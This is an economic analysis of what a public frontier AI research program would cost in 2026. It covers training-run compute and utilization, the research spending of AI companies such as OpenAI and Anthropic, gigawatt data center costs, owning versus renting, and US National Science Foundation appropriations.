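Reinforcement learning comes after pretraining. The model attempts tasks many times, and the software strengthens whatever led to success. Until 2024, according to Epoch AI, most developers used about a hundred times as much compute for pretraining as for everything after it, so an analyst could ignore the later stages. Developers then found that reinforcement learning could teach models to reason at length before answering, and they scaled it up quickly.

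Reasoning models make these estimates less reliable. Test scores are no longer a good guide to training compute, because these models also score higher by using more compute on each answer. Epoch AI therefore gives no figure for OpenAI's o1 and o3 or Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even where model size and the amount of pretraining data are public, they can now be used to estimate only part of the run.

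Utilization also drops during reinforcement learning, because the model writes each attempt one token at a time, which leaves much of a chip's capacity idle. Denain and Wu assume 15–35% utilization for pretraining on the H800, a version of the H100 with slower connections. For reinforcement learning, they give 5–20% in their main text and 1–10% in their appendix, which suggests that little evidence is available.

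Suppose that half of a 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP run is reinforcement learning at 10% utilization and the other half is pretraining at 40%. The run would take about 880 million chip-hours instead of 350 million, and cost $1.8 billion instead of $700 million. Grok 4 may have had a split like this, since a slide at its launch seemed to show about as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining. That wouldn't necessarily raise Epoch AI's $490 million estimate, which is calculated from chip-hours. If the chip-hours are right, low utilization means xAI got fewer operations for its money.

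There is also no agreement on what to count as part of a training run. Epoch AI asks whether a small model's training compute should include the compute used to train a larger model that generated its training data. A company that already owns the larger model can treat it as free, but a public project starting from nothing would have to build one or pay for access.

Reinforcement learning can also make a good model cheaper. Epoch AI estimates very roughly that the new techniques let developers cut pretraining compute by a factor of ten without losing performance, and OpenAI probably trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5 even though GPT-5 was better at many useful tasks. It is unclear how much of this saving Scientist AI could get. Its 2026 design forbids rewards for the consequences of an answer but presumably allows rewards for accurate probabilities. If the techniques work poorly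 with this design, the project would need a larger pretraining run than a company does to reach the same ability.

### Why some headline figures are so low

In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek released V3, a model that competed with the best American ones, and reported a training cost of $5.576 million. Many people took this figure as the cost of building such a model, and as evidence that American companies were wasting money.

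The figure is correct, but it covers only the rental cost of the chips. DeepSeek's technical report counts 2.788 million H800-hours and multiplies them by an assumed rental price of $2 per hour. V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which takes about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than a hundredth of Grok 4's total. At 40% utilization, the formula gives 2.3 million chip-hours and $4.6 million, which is consistent with DeepSeek's count.

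According to the same report, the total leaves out earlier research and experiments on the model's design, algorithms and data, which DeepSeek used to decide which run to do. The $5.576 million also excludes salaries. At OpenAI and two smaller Chinese companies, the three for which Denain and Wu could make the comparison, final runs made up well under a quarter of spending on research compute.

The headline figure for DeepSeek's V3 also excludes the purchase of the hardware. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s for just under two months. Assuming $30,000 per chip, including its share of the server and network, buying them would cost about $61 million, eleven times the headline figure. DeepSeek could spread that cost over years of other work. A newcomer buying the same chips for one run would need the full sum up front, and one renting them would need to find an owner willing to rent them out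 for two months.

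## Estimating a year of model development

The final training run accounts for a small part of a developer's research spending. Denain and Wu estimate that final runs took 9.6% of research compute spending at OpenAI, 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax. Z.ai and MiniMax are Chinese AI companies that listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026 and had to publish detailed accounts. OpenAI spent more than 20 times as much on research compute as either of them, so the pattern holds at very different levels of spending.

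### What the rest of the research budget buys

Much of the spending on development pays for experiments. Suppose a company plans a final run the size of Grok 4's, at $700 million. It first runs 200 experiments at 1% of full size, for $1.4 billion in total, and ten at 10%, for another $700 million. One full-size attempt then fails, adding $700 million. Including the final run, the company has spent $3.5 billion, only a fifth of it on the model it releases. These numbers are invented, but they show how quickly small experiments add up.

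Data can be expensive too, because developers generate some of their training examples with existing models. Generating 10 trillion tokens with a 100-billion-parameter model takes 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a third of the compute needed to train a model of that size on those tokens. But generating text uses chips much less efficiently than training does. At 10% utilization for generation and 40% for training, generating the tokens would take a third more chip-hours than training on them.

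Research compute also covers testing and models that the company never releases. Experiments waste more chip time than a final run does, because chips sit idle while researchers fix a bug or restart a failed job, and the company still pays for them. Denain and Wu therefore caution that their percentages are shares of spending. Final runs probably make up a larger share of the computation than of the spending.

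### How OpenAI divided its compute in 2024

Press reports put OpenAI's 2024 spending at $3 billion for training compute, $1.8 billion for inference and $1 billion for research compute. The last figure understates what OpenAI bought that year, because OpenAI spreads the cost of research compute over several years in its accounts. Epoch AI assumed two years, which implies that OpenAI bought $2 billion of research compute in 2024. Adding training compute brings the research total to $5 billion, nearly three-quarters of the $6.8 billion spent on compute overall. If OpenAI spread the cost over three years, the research total would be $6 billion.

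Epoch AI estimates that about $500 million of this went to the final runs of released models, mostly GPT-4.5. It assumes that GPT-4.5's final run used 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per GPU-hour. Even with every input at its highest value, the run would have cost about $1.2 billion, less than a quarter of the research total.

The reports draw on documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, so their figures for the last months of the year are projections. The inference figure also presumably excludes what Microsoft spent running OpenAI's models in its own products.

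### Anthropic's accounts for 2025

Epoch AI took three figures for Anthropic from an article in The Information: revenue of $4.5 billion, a loss of $5.2 billion and a gross margin of 40%. Revenue plus the loss gives total costs of $9.7 billion. The gross margin is the share of revenue left after paying to serve customers, so serving them cost the other 60%, or $2.7 billion. The Information also reported that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training its models, which Epoch AI treats as research compute. That leaves $2.9 billion for staff and everything else.

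The inference figure is the least reliable because the cost of serving customers can include things other than compute, such as customer support. At a gross margin of 50%, the estimate would fall to $2.25 billion. The revenue figure is close to the $4.6 billion that Anthropic's prospectus later gave (Parekh, 2026, *AI: Anthropic’s S-1*).

For MiniMax and Z.ai, Epoch AI could take most of the figures directly from company filings.

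| | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | Z.ai, first half of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $4.5 billion | $53 million | $27 million |
| Total costs | $9.7 billion | $314 million | $312 million |
| Research compute | $4.1 billion (42%) | $142 million (45%) | $183 million (59%) |
| Inference | $2.7 billion (28%) | $38 million (12%) | $9 million (3%) |
| Staff | $2.9 billion (30%), including other costs | $48 million (15%) | $72 million (23%) |
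| Other | included with staff | $86 million (27%) | $48 million (15%) |

Research made up about 60% of compute spending at Anthropic, 79% at MiniMax and 95% at Z.ai. The differences mostly reflect how many customers each company served. A public laboratory's split would be closer to that of Z.ai, which spent almost seven times its revenue on research compute.

### Compute spending in late 2026

Anthropic spent about $6.8 billion on compute in 2025, less than it now spends in a quarter. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) gives $8.945 billion as the total for the first half of 2026. Parekh calculates that Anthropic spent 48 cents on compute for each dollar of revenue in the second quarter, which comes to about $5.6 billion and leaves $3.4 billion for the first. The third-quarter bill was nearly $10 billion, almost three times the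 first-quarter figure. About $5 billion of it was for compute bought on short-term contracts, according to Caijing's *Anthropic第三季度营收170亿美元* (2026), so part of the increase reflects higher prices rather than more computation.

Serving customers appears to take a smaller share of compute than in 2025, despite fast revenue growth. Most of the first-half compute bill went to research and development and less than a third to serving customers, according to *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026). Serving customers therefore cost less than about 18 cents per dollar of revenue. At that rate, the third quarter's $17 billion of revenue would have required at most $3.1 billion of compute, or 31% of that quarter's compute bill. Some of the remainder may have gone to other internal uses, so a reasonable range for research is 50–70% of the bill, or $5 billion to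 $7 billion for the quarter.

OpenAI spends more, reportedly $16 billion on compute in 2025, and its president, Greg Brockman, testified that it would spend $50 billion in 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). The paper also cites a projection that OpenAI would spend about $9 billion on research compute in 2025, or 56% of that year's bill. If that share stays the same, OpenAI will spend about $28 billion on research compute in 2026. The share may be lower, since it had already fallen from nearly three-quarters in 2024.

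The $50 billion is planned spending, but it is in line with OpenAI's recent growth. The data centers OpenAI rents had 0.2 gigawatts of power capacity at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025, according to company figures cited by Epoch AI. Capacity roughly tripled each year, and $50 billion would be about three times what OpenAI spent on compute in 2025.

### What the staff would cost

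Anthropic's employees cost it $1.7 billion in the third quarter, or $107,000 per worker per month, according to *Anthropic’s employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter* (Kabir, 2026). That implies about 5,300 employees at an average cost of nearly $1.3 million each per year.

Much of this pay is in company shares. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports Negative 3% GAAP Margin After Stock Compensation and Related Expenses* (2026) gives $1.07 billion of stock-based pay for the quarter. If Kabir's total includes this stock-based pay, the rest comes to about $475,000 per employee per year. The average covers salespeople and office staff, and senior researchers presumably earn well above it.

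Public employers pay far less. Salaries on the General Schedule, the main pay scale for US federal employees, top out at just under $200,000 a year. Anthropic's average cost per employee is more than six times that, and more than twice even without the shares. The gap in pay is somewhat smaller because Anthropic's cost also includes benefits and payroll taxes. Contractors run most of the US national laboratories and can pay above the federal scale.

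A full research program would need fewer people than Anthropic because it would have little to sell. GPT-4's 284 contributors and Gemini Ultra's 941 give a rough idea of the size. Five hundred people at $300,000 each would cost $150 million a year. A more realistic program might have 1,500 people at $500,000 each, for $750 million. Paying 2,500 people Anthropic's average would cost about $3.2 billion.

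Low pay would save the program little. Paying all 1,500 people in the middle case Anthropic's average would add about $1.2 billion a year, compared with more than $15 billion for compute. Researchers who choose the wrong experiments could easily waste more than the extra $1.2 billion. Public pay scales are therefore a problem mainly because they make hiring harder, and a government would probably have to set up the program outside its civil service.

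### The price of a full research program

The three estimates below differ mainly in which company's compute bill they use. The low case doubles Anthropic's bill for the first half of 2026. The middle case uses Anthropic's bill for the whole year, assuming the company spends as much in the fourth quarter as in the third. The high case uses OpenAI's plan for 2026.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
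| Company's yearly compute bill | $17.9 billion | $28.7 billion | $50 billion |
| Share for research | 50% | 60% | 56% |
| Research compute | $8.9 billion | $17.2 billion | $28 billion |
| Staff | $0.2 billion | $0.8 billion | $3.2 billion |
| Data, outside testing and security | $0.4 billion | $0.9 billion | $1.4 billion |
| **Total for one year** | **about $9.5 billion** | **about $19 billion** | **about $33 billion** |

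The allowance for data, outside testing and security is 5% of research compute, which is a guess. Other costs were 15% of the total at Z.ai and 27% at MiniMax, but those figures presumably include marketing and other commercial expenses. The allowance excludes the compute used to generate data and test models, which is already in the research line.

The cost of a training run offers a rough check. At October's prices, a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would cost about $1.9 billion. If final runs take between 9.6% and 22.6% of research compute, a program with one such run a year would spend $8 billion to $20 billion on research compute. That range covers the low and middle cases, but the high case would need a larger run or several runs a year.

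All three cases describe 2026. Josh You writes in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that the company's compute spending is growing about fourfold a year, so even the high case could soon be out of date.

A program that stayed behind the frontier could spend far less. At the rates in their filings, MiniMax and Z.ai were spending only about $190 million and $370 million a year on research compute. A follower can skip many experiments because the leaders have already found what works. It can also train on the leaders' output. Denain and Wu cite Anthropic's statement that MiniMax extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Claude.

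MiniMax's relatively high spending on final runs fits this explanation, but Z.ai's doesn't. Even MiniMax's share drops to about 12% without its video models, whose training cost is very uncertain. Denain and Wu consider the evidence inconclusive.

A Scientist AI program would have less to copy because its training method is new. It could still learn a lot from others about processing data and running large numbers of chips, but it would have to run its own experiments on the method. The low case already partly accounts for following other developers, since it matches Anthropic's spending in early 2026 rather than today's.

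### Whether customers make the comparison unfair

Companies get much of this money back from customers, but a public laboratory wouldn't. Anthropic's operations brought in $3.9 billion more cash than they used in the first half of 2026. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that by the end of June the company had raised a total of about $141 billion from investors and still had about $131 billion. On this view, Anthropic's net cost for frontier research is almost nothing, while a public program would cost taxpayers the full $19 billion.

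The full cost is the right figure to compare with science agencies' budgets, although the objection is correct about who ends up paying. The program has to pay for its chips and staff whether or not a company could earn the money back, so the share of a science budget it would take stays the same. Science agencies also don't deduct the commercial value of discoveries from their budgets.

Not all frontier companies recover their costs. OpenAI had revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion in 2025, according to press reports summarized in Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. Investors covered most of the difference in the hope of later profits. Anthropic's position isn't secure either. It told investors that it needs "significant" revenue growth to meet its obligations and that many of its customers have no long-term contracts, according to Rubio-Licht's *Anthropic’s spending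 exposes AI’s profit problem* (2026).

A public program could charge for access, but it would struggle to cover its costs. Anthropic spent at most 18 cents on compute to earn each dollar in early 2026. If the program spent 18 cents, it would need about $21 billion of sales to cover the middle case's research compute, more than four times Anthropic's 2025 revenue. Parekh credits Anthropic's growth to Claude Code and Claude Cowork, which are agents, and a developer of non-agentic AI could not sell such products. It could charge AI companies for checking their agents' actions, but how much they would pay is unknown.

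A public program's lack of customers matters more for keeping up with a rival company. When a company's models improve, it can sell more, and lenders will finance new chips against expected sales. Epoch AI describes $34.5 billion of such debt for Anthropic's chips, most of it at 5.75% interest with a partial guarantee from the chip designer Broadcom. Investors wanted 8.5% for the part without a guarantee. A government with good credit can usually borrow at lower rates, but a better model brings it no extra income to repay the debt. To match a rival's growth, a public program would need a larger appropriation every year.

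## Pricing a gigawatt data center

A program that rents its compute owns none of it when the contract ends, and the alternative is to build a data center. Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt site costs $38 billion. The estimate comes from a model, published in May 2026, of a typical American data center owned by a hyperscaler. Hyperscalers are the few companies, such as Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta, that own very large fleets of data centers. In the model, the site takes all its power from the grid and uses only one kind of server, Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a cabinet holding 72 chips.

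### What the $38 billion buys

Servers and networking for a gigawatt data center cost $26 billion, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, a guide to its data center estimates. The other $12 billion pays for the buildings, the land, and utility works such as substations. Google's spending on technical infrastructure is split in almost the same proportions. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that about 65% of it went to servers and networking and 35% to data centers in the third quarter of 2026.

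*How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025) summarizes a more detailed breakdown by the brokerage Bernstein for the same kind of server. Bernstein's total is $35 billion per gigawatt. The dollar figures below are its percentages multiplied by that total.

| Item | Share | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips | 39% | $13.7 billion |
| Networking | 13% | $4.6 billion |
| Ordinary processors | 3% | $1.1 billion |
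| Storage | 1–1.5% | $0.4 billion |
| Electrical and mechanical equipment | almost a third | about $11.5 billion |
| Everything else, including the building shell and land | the remainder | about $3.7 billion |

If networking accounts for the same share of computing hardware in Epoch AI's model, the $26 billion splits into about $20 billion for servers and $6 billion for networking.

Nvidia's gross profit accounts for about 29% ($10 billion) of Bernstein's total. A buyer could avoid part of that by using chips designed for a single company, as Google does, but Bernstein estimates that this would save only about 19% of the cost of the whole site. Even 1,000 acres of land at $250,000 an acre would cost $250 million, less than 1% of the total.

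Power equipment costs much more than land. In Bernstein's breakdown, generators and turbines account for about 6% of the total, transformers 5% and backup power supplies 4%. A site that can't get enough power from the grid also needs its own power plant. The consulting firm McKinsey assumes $2.2 billion to $3.2 billion per gigawatt for generation and transmission, according to MUFG's *Projected 5 Year AI CapEx Spend Larger than Most Global Economies* (2025). Epoch AI's $38 billion figure excludes this cost.

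Running the site is cheap by comparison, at $0.9 billion a year. Epoch AI assumes that the computing equipment runs at 71% of its maximum power on average, that cooling and other overheads add 14%, and that electricity costs 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour:

1,000,000 kW × 0.71 × 1.14 × 8,760 hours × $0.0834 ≈ $590 million

Most of the rest goes to maintenance, staff and taxes. Bernstein's estimate of the electricity bill is more than twice as high, at $1.3 billion, because it assumes 15 cents per kilowatt-hour and a full gigawatt of demand all year. The $0.7 billion difference is small compared with the yearly cost of the chips.

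### Turning the price into a yearly cost

Epoch AI annualizes the purchase price by multiplying it by a capital recovery factor:

capital recovery factor = r(1 + r)ⁿ ÷ ((1 + r)ⁿ − 1)

This is the loan formula from the computing hall example in another form, with r again the interest rate and n the life in years. For r, Epoch AI uses the average return that lenders and shareholders expect from companies in computer services. It arrives at factors of 0.24 for servers and networking and 0.13 for buildings. A rate of 9%, with a life of 5.5 years for servers and 14 years for buildings, reproduces both:

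servers: 0.09 × 1.606 ÷ 0.606 ≈ 0.24

buildings: 0.09 × 3.342 ÷ 2.342 ≈ 0.13

The yearly cost is then:

$26 billion × 0.24 + $12 billion × 0.13 + $0.9 billion ≈ $8.7 billion

Epoch AI's own result is $8.5 billion. The small difference comes from rounding and from how Epoch AI treats land. Land doesn't wear out, so Epoch AI counts only what the money tied up in it could have earned elsewhere.

Servers account for almost three-quarters of the yearly cost, so the total depends mostly on how long they last. The table starts from Epoch AI's figure of $8.5 billion and varies only the lifespan of the servers and networking equipment, with interest held at 9%.

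| Server life | Recovery factor | Servers and networking, per year | Whole site, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 0.395 | $10.3 billion | $12.6 billion |
| 4 years | 0.309 | $8.0 billion | $10.3 billion |
| 5.5 years | 0.238 | $6.2 billion | $8.5 billion |
| 6 years | 0.223 | $5.8 billion | $8.1 billion |
| 7 years | 0.199 | $5.2 billion | $7.5 billion |

Epoch AI estimates an annual cost of about $13 billion for a three-year life and $7 billion for a seven-year life. Before interest, the owner has to recover $8.7 billion of the purchase price each year over three years, but only $3.7 billion a year over seven. The extra interest on a longer loan offsets only part of that difference.

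Companies and analysts disagree about how long AI hardware stays useful. Google tells investors that its servers generally have useful lives of six years, while McKinsey assumes that owners replace AI chips every four years. The argument for a shorter life is that newer chips do the same work for much less money. If performance per dollar keeps improving by 49% a year, a dollar will buy 3.3 times as much performance after three years.

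Old chips keep some value when better ones appear. H100s were several years old when the shortage of early 2026 pushed up their rental price. A useful life of five or six years therefore looks reasonable for accounting purposes. A program that always uses the newest chips should assume three or four years, unless it can reuse or sell the old ones.

### Why other estimates differ

The estimates disagree partly because a gigawatt can mean the power used by the servers alone, by all the computing equipment, or by the whole facility including cooling. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* gave a cost of $44 billion per gigawatt of server power. The later figure of $38 billion is per gigawatt of all computing equipment, which uses about 14% more power than the servers do. Dividing $44 billion by 1.14 gives $38.6 billion, so the two estimates almost agree. Per gigawatt of total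 facility power, both come to roughly $30 billion.

Bernstein's $35 billion figure may also be for a gigawatt of total power. At $5.9 million per server cabinet, including its share of the building, $35 billion buys about 5,900 cabinets, and a gigawatt divided among them is 169 kilowatts each. If that includes cooling, Bernstein's site is somewhat more expensive than Epoch AI's.

The cost also depends on the generation of chips. Nvidia has given a range of $50 billion to $60 billion, which Bernstein's analysts think anticipated more expensive future products. The electronics manufacturer Foxconn has since estimated up to $47 billion for a site with Vera Rubin, the generation after the GB200's, according to Wccftech's *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt*. The site would hold up to 3,557 cabinets at about $9.1 million each, or $32 billion in total. Foxconn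 also expects the hardware's annual depreciation to be about six times the cost of power. With a power bill of $1.3 billion a year, that implies a hardware life of about four years.

Epoch AI has found almost no trend in chip cost per watt and uses the same cost for every generation. Foxconn's figure suggests this may no longer hold, so $38 billion could be too low for a site that a government ordered today. Newer servers also do more computation per watt, so the cost of computation can fall even when the cost per gigawatt rises.

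IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, gives a much higher figure of about $80 billion to fill a one-gigawatt site, according to an article quoted by the Hacker News commenter kenjackson. Kenjackson's own rough estimate for the chips alone was $30 billion. Krishna may have counted two generations of chips, since replacing every cabinet in Foxconn's site once would bring its cost to $79 billion, but this is only a guess. Otherwise, his figure is hard to reconcile with the itemized estimates.

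### Sites that exist and sites under construction

No other data center yet comes close in computing capacity to SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, which has 1.5 million H100-equivalents. Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has just 7% of that capacity, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Epoch AI's *Largest AI Data Center* forecasts that no site will be much larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027, and that two will be larger after that, QTS Cedar Rapids in Iowa and Meta's Hyperion in Louisiana.

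Meta's Hyperion data center in Louisiana covers 2,250 hectares, and Meta aims to have 1.5 gigawatts there by late 2027, according to *AI datacenters now demand 5 gigawatt power*. Epoch AI projects that the site will have computing power equivalent to 3.7 million H100 chips by January 2028. Fitzgerald reports that Meta owns 20% of its data center projects in Louisiana and Texas, which together should cost $41 billion, and will lease the finished facilities. Outside investors provide most of the money, and Meta pays them back through rent.

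Stargate is OpenAI's program of very large data centers with partners such as Oracle. Its best-documented site is in Abilene, Texas. Epoch AI compared six sources on the power of each building there, including company statements, satellite images of the cooling equipment and chip specifications. Their estimates ranged from 139 to 190 megawatts, and Epoch AI settled on 147. Seven such buildings would draw about a gigawatt of total power. By December 2025, the site was running about 100,000 GB200 chips and using more than 200 megawatts, according to the Carnegie Endowment report *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026).

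Phillips-Robins and colleagues find that all of Europe's major publicly reported AI data centers together appear to have less computing power than one campus in New Carlisle, Indiana, which Amazon built for Anthropic. Epoch AI estimates that the campus had about 500,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, which is a third of what Colossus 2 has now.

### What the hyperscalers spend, and how much of it is for frontier AI

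Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent more than $210 billion on capital equipment in the third quarter of 2026 and more than $515 billion in the first nine months. Fitzgerald adds up their latest guidance for the whole year:

| Company | Expected capital spending, 2026 |
|---|---|
| Amazon | $220 billion |
| Google | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | $170 billion |
| Meta | $135–145 billion |
| **Total** | **$720–740 billion** |

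*AI spending surge puts tech giants’ cash flow under scrutiny* (Chang, 2026) likewise puts the total above $720 billion. Some of the increase over earlier years reflects higher prices. In the spring, Microsoft attributed $25 billion of its planned 2026 spending to more expensive memory chips and other components, Tom's Hardware reports in *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion*. Microsoft then planned to spend $190 billion. Its latest cut, to $170 billion, followed delays in capacity it had expected from outside suppliers, according to *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026).

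The companies have not yet given figures for 2027, but Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more", and Google says its spending will "increase significantly". Fitzgerald thinks the four will probably spend a trillion dollars in total. The research firm TrendForce expects nine American and Chinese companies to spend more than $1.5 trillion, up from $957 billion in 2026, according to Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*. S&P Global Ratings expects investment in AI infrastructure to pass $1.3 trillion by 2027, according to Gibson's *AI infrastructure investment will power past $1,3trn by 2027* (2026).

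At $38 billion each, $730 billion would pay for 19 one-gigawatt sites. But some of that money isn't for AI. In the third quarter, only $51.1 billion of Amazon's $78.7 billion went to its cloud division, AWS. Amazon also has warehouses and a delivery network to pay for.

Much of the AI spending isn't for frontier models. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI together used 20–30% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. The frontier laboratories inside Google and Meta used roughly another 15%. The rest ran smaller developers' models, scientific and image models, and the systems that choose what people see on social media. Google said that about half of its AI compute went to its cloud business. By outside estimates, Meta used about half of its own for recommendations and advertising in mid-2025.

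Frontier developers had 35–45% of the world's AI compute, and research takes perhaps 60% of what they use, so about a quarter of the world's AI compute went to frontier research. That share has probably risen in 2026, because Anthropic and OpenAI have been adding compute faster than the industry as a whole. Even so, comparing $730 billion with a science budget would overstate the cost of frontier research several times over. It would also compare capital spending with yearly funding.

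The total also leaves out Google's $924 billion of future purchase commitments and most of the cost of Meta's leased sites. Both will become spending later.

### Owning against renting

Renting a gigawatt data center costs more than owning one over several years. In August 2026, Dylan Patel, who heads SemiAnalysis, put the rent for chips and facility together at $10 million to $15 million per megawatt a year, according to Stock Alarm's *What Is One Megawatt of AI Worth?*. Patel counts the power used for cooling, and a site with a gigawatt of computing equipment needs about 1.2 gigawatts in total. Renting it would therefore cost $12 billion to $18 billion a year, compared with $8.5 billion a year to own it.

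OpenAI's accounts support this range. If its capacity grew steadily during 2025, its $16 billion compute bill for that year works out at about $13 billion per gigawatt. New capacity can be much more expensive. Phillips-Robins and colleagues calculate that a new 100-megawatt site can earn almost $200 million a month, or $24 billion a year per gigawatt. According to SendTech Times, Google has agreed to pay SpaceX $920 million a month for about 110,000 Nvidia chips. That is $11.50 per chip-hour, about three times the April rental price of a B200.

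The middle case for a full research program included $17.2 billion of rented research compute, enough to rent between 1 and 1.4 sites of this size. Owning the sites instead would cut the program's total cost, including staff, data, testing and security, from about $19 billion a year to between $10 billion and $14 billion. Replacing the chips every three years would raise that range to between $14 billion and $20 billion, eliminating most of the saving.

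If a government borrowed at 4% interest instead of 9%, the site's yearly cost would fall from $8.5 billion to about $7.3 billion. This somewhat overstates the advantage of public ownership, because part of the return that investors demand compensates them for the risk that nobody will want the chips. If a government owned the site, taxpayers would carry that risk without compensation. A government might also pay more than the prices Epoch AI assumes for a hyperscaler, because it would be a first-time buyer.

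This depends on keeping the site busy, because an owner pays nearly the full $8.5 billion a year whether the chips run or not. A program that used half the capacity would pay as much per useful chip-hour as if it fully used a site costing $17 billion a year, so owning would have no clear advantage over renting.

Renting is faster than building if someone has chips available, because gigawatt sites take about two years to build. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate an average of 22 months from approval to first operation in the United Arab Emirates and 24 months in the United States. Most of the other countries they studied need two to three years, and Germany is the slowest.

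By one estimate, a one-year delay costs a commercial 100-megawatt site in the United States $543 million over its life, more than a doubling of electricity prices would. Most of that is lost income from customers, which a public program wouldn't have. But a public program would have to keep renting computing capacity for another year, at $12 billion to $18 billion for the equivalent of a gigawatt site. If the chips had already arrived and were waiting for power, it would also pay about $7.7 billion a year for idle equipment and buildings.

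Public procurement tends to cause delays. In June 2025, when the Abilene site received its first chips, the European Commission had just collected 76 expressions of interest in its planned AI "gigafactories". A year later, Phillips-Robins and colleagues found that no construction had begun. Open tenders protect taxpayers from favoritism, but they work badly when prices move quickly. A government that fixed its specification in 2026 and bought in 2028 would get either an outdated design or a contract dispute.

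Yearly budgets make both renting and buying harder. US agencies generally can't commit money that Congress hasn't appropriated, so they would struggle to sign the long rental contracts that get the best prices. If the program buys, it needs most of the $38 billion within about two years, while still renting chips for its researchers. If the legislature stopped the funding halfway, the government would own expensive empty buildings. This risk is smaller if the government builds in stages, as companies do, and orders the chips, which usually arrive last anyway, only when each building is nearly ready.

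Obsolescence is the best argument for renting. A tenant with a one-year contract can move to newer chips when it ends, while an owner has to spend another $26 billion or keep the old ones. If chips kept improving at the recent rate, a rival could buy the same computing capacity for about $2.9 billion after 5.5 years. The record for power capacity at a single data center has also doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI. If that continued, a site designed to match the current record would have less than a fifth of the new record capacity when it opened two years later. The buildings and grid connection keep more of their value than the chips, so a government could own those and lease the chips, which would limit its upfront cost to about $12 billion.

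Owning a data center is better for security than renting one, because the owner decides who enters the building, who maintains the machines and whether anything connects to the internet. A tenant has to trust its landlord with much of this, and the landlord may be a competitor. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic, for example, rents all of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2 from SpaceXAI for up to $15 billion a year. If a public program supplied safeguards for AI companies' agents and rented space to run them, its landlord could be a company whose agents the safeguards check. Renting an entire building and controlling access to it would help, though the landlord could still refuse to renew the lease.

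## Reading United States science budgets

The share of a US science agency's budget that these costs represent depends on which budget figure one uses, because agencies have several for each year. Official documents for fiscal 2026, which began in October 2025, list $17.8 billion, $9 billion, $8.75 billion, $7 billion and $3.9 billion for the National Science Foundation. Only the $8.75 billion is an appropriation. A $1 billion project would equal 11% of the appropriation, 6% of the largest figure and 26% of the smallest.

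### From request to appropriation

The largest figure is an authorization. Authorizing laws set an agency's goals and how much it may receive, but the agency can't spend anything until Congress appropriates the money in a separate law. The Congressional Research Service's *The National Science Foundation (NSF)* (2026) gives the $17.8 billion as the authorized level for 2026, but Congress later appropriated less than half of that amount.

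The yearly process starts with the president's budget request, which has no legal force. The House and Senate appropriations committees then each write 12 bills, and the agencies in each bill compete for shares of its total. The two chambers must agree on the text of each bill before the president can sign it into law.

If the House and Senate haven't agreed on appropriations by October 1, Congress can pass a continuing resolution, which keeps agencies running at existing funding levels until a set date. Without one, agencies that have no appropriation shut down. Continuing resolutions normally bar agencies from starting new programs, with specific exceptions that budget staff call anomalies. For fiscal 2025 Congress passed only continuing resolutions, and the National Science Foundation's funding stayed at the 2024 level all year.

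The table follows the foundation's budget through the last two rounds.

| Stage | Fiscal 2026 | Fiscal 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| President's request | $3.90 billion (May 2025) | $3.96 billion (April 2026) |
| House committee bill | $7.0 billion (September 2025) | $7.0 billion (spring 2026) |
| Senate committee bill | $9.0 billion (July 2025) | $8.83 billion (November 2026) |
| Continuing resolution | 2025 level, to January 30, 2026 | 2026 level, to December 11, 2026 |
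| Appropriation | $8.75 billion (January 2026) | none yet |

President Trump signed the 2026 appropriation on January 23, almost four months into the fiscal year, according to the House Appropriations Committee's *Advancing American Strength* (2026). The 2027 bills are also late. *Senate Science Funding Proposals Revealed* (McKenzie, 2026) reports that Senate appropriators published theirs on November 12, proposing a modest increase for the National Science Foundation, while the House committee wanted a 20% cut. The exact Senate figure, $8.83 billion, comes from *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*, an analysis by the Stand Up for Science Foundation, an advocacy group.

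Some press reports may put the 2027 request at $4.9 billion. The difference is $900 million for an Antarctic research ship, which the administration wants Congress to fund outside the yearly appropriations.

### The position in December 2026

Congress has not passed a 2027 appropriation for the foundation, and the current continuing resolution runs out on December 11. *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* (Trapnell, 2026) describes another continuing resolution, lasting until February or March, as the most likely outcome. If Congress doesn't pass one, agencies will face their third funding lapse of 2026. The main obstacle is a disagreement between the parties about limiting money for the war with Iran, as reported in *Government Shutdown Talks Stall Over Iran War Funding Limits* (Henderson, 2026).

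Until Congress decides, the best denominator is still $8.75 billion, the latest full-year amount in law, which the continuing resolution extends. The resolution covers only 72 days, or about $1.7 billion at that rate, so comparing it with a yearly cost requires converting it to a yearly amount first.

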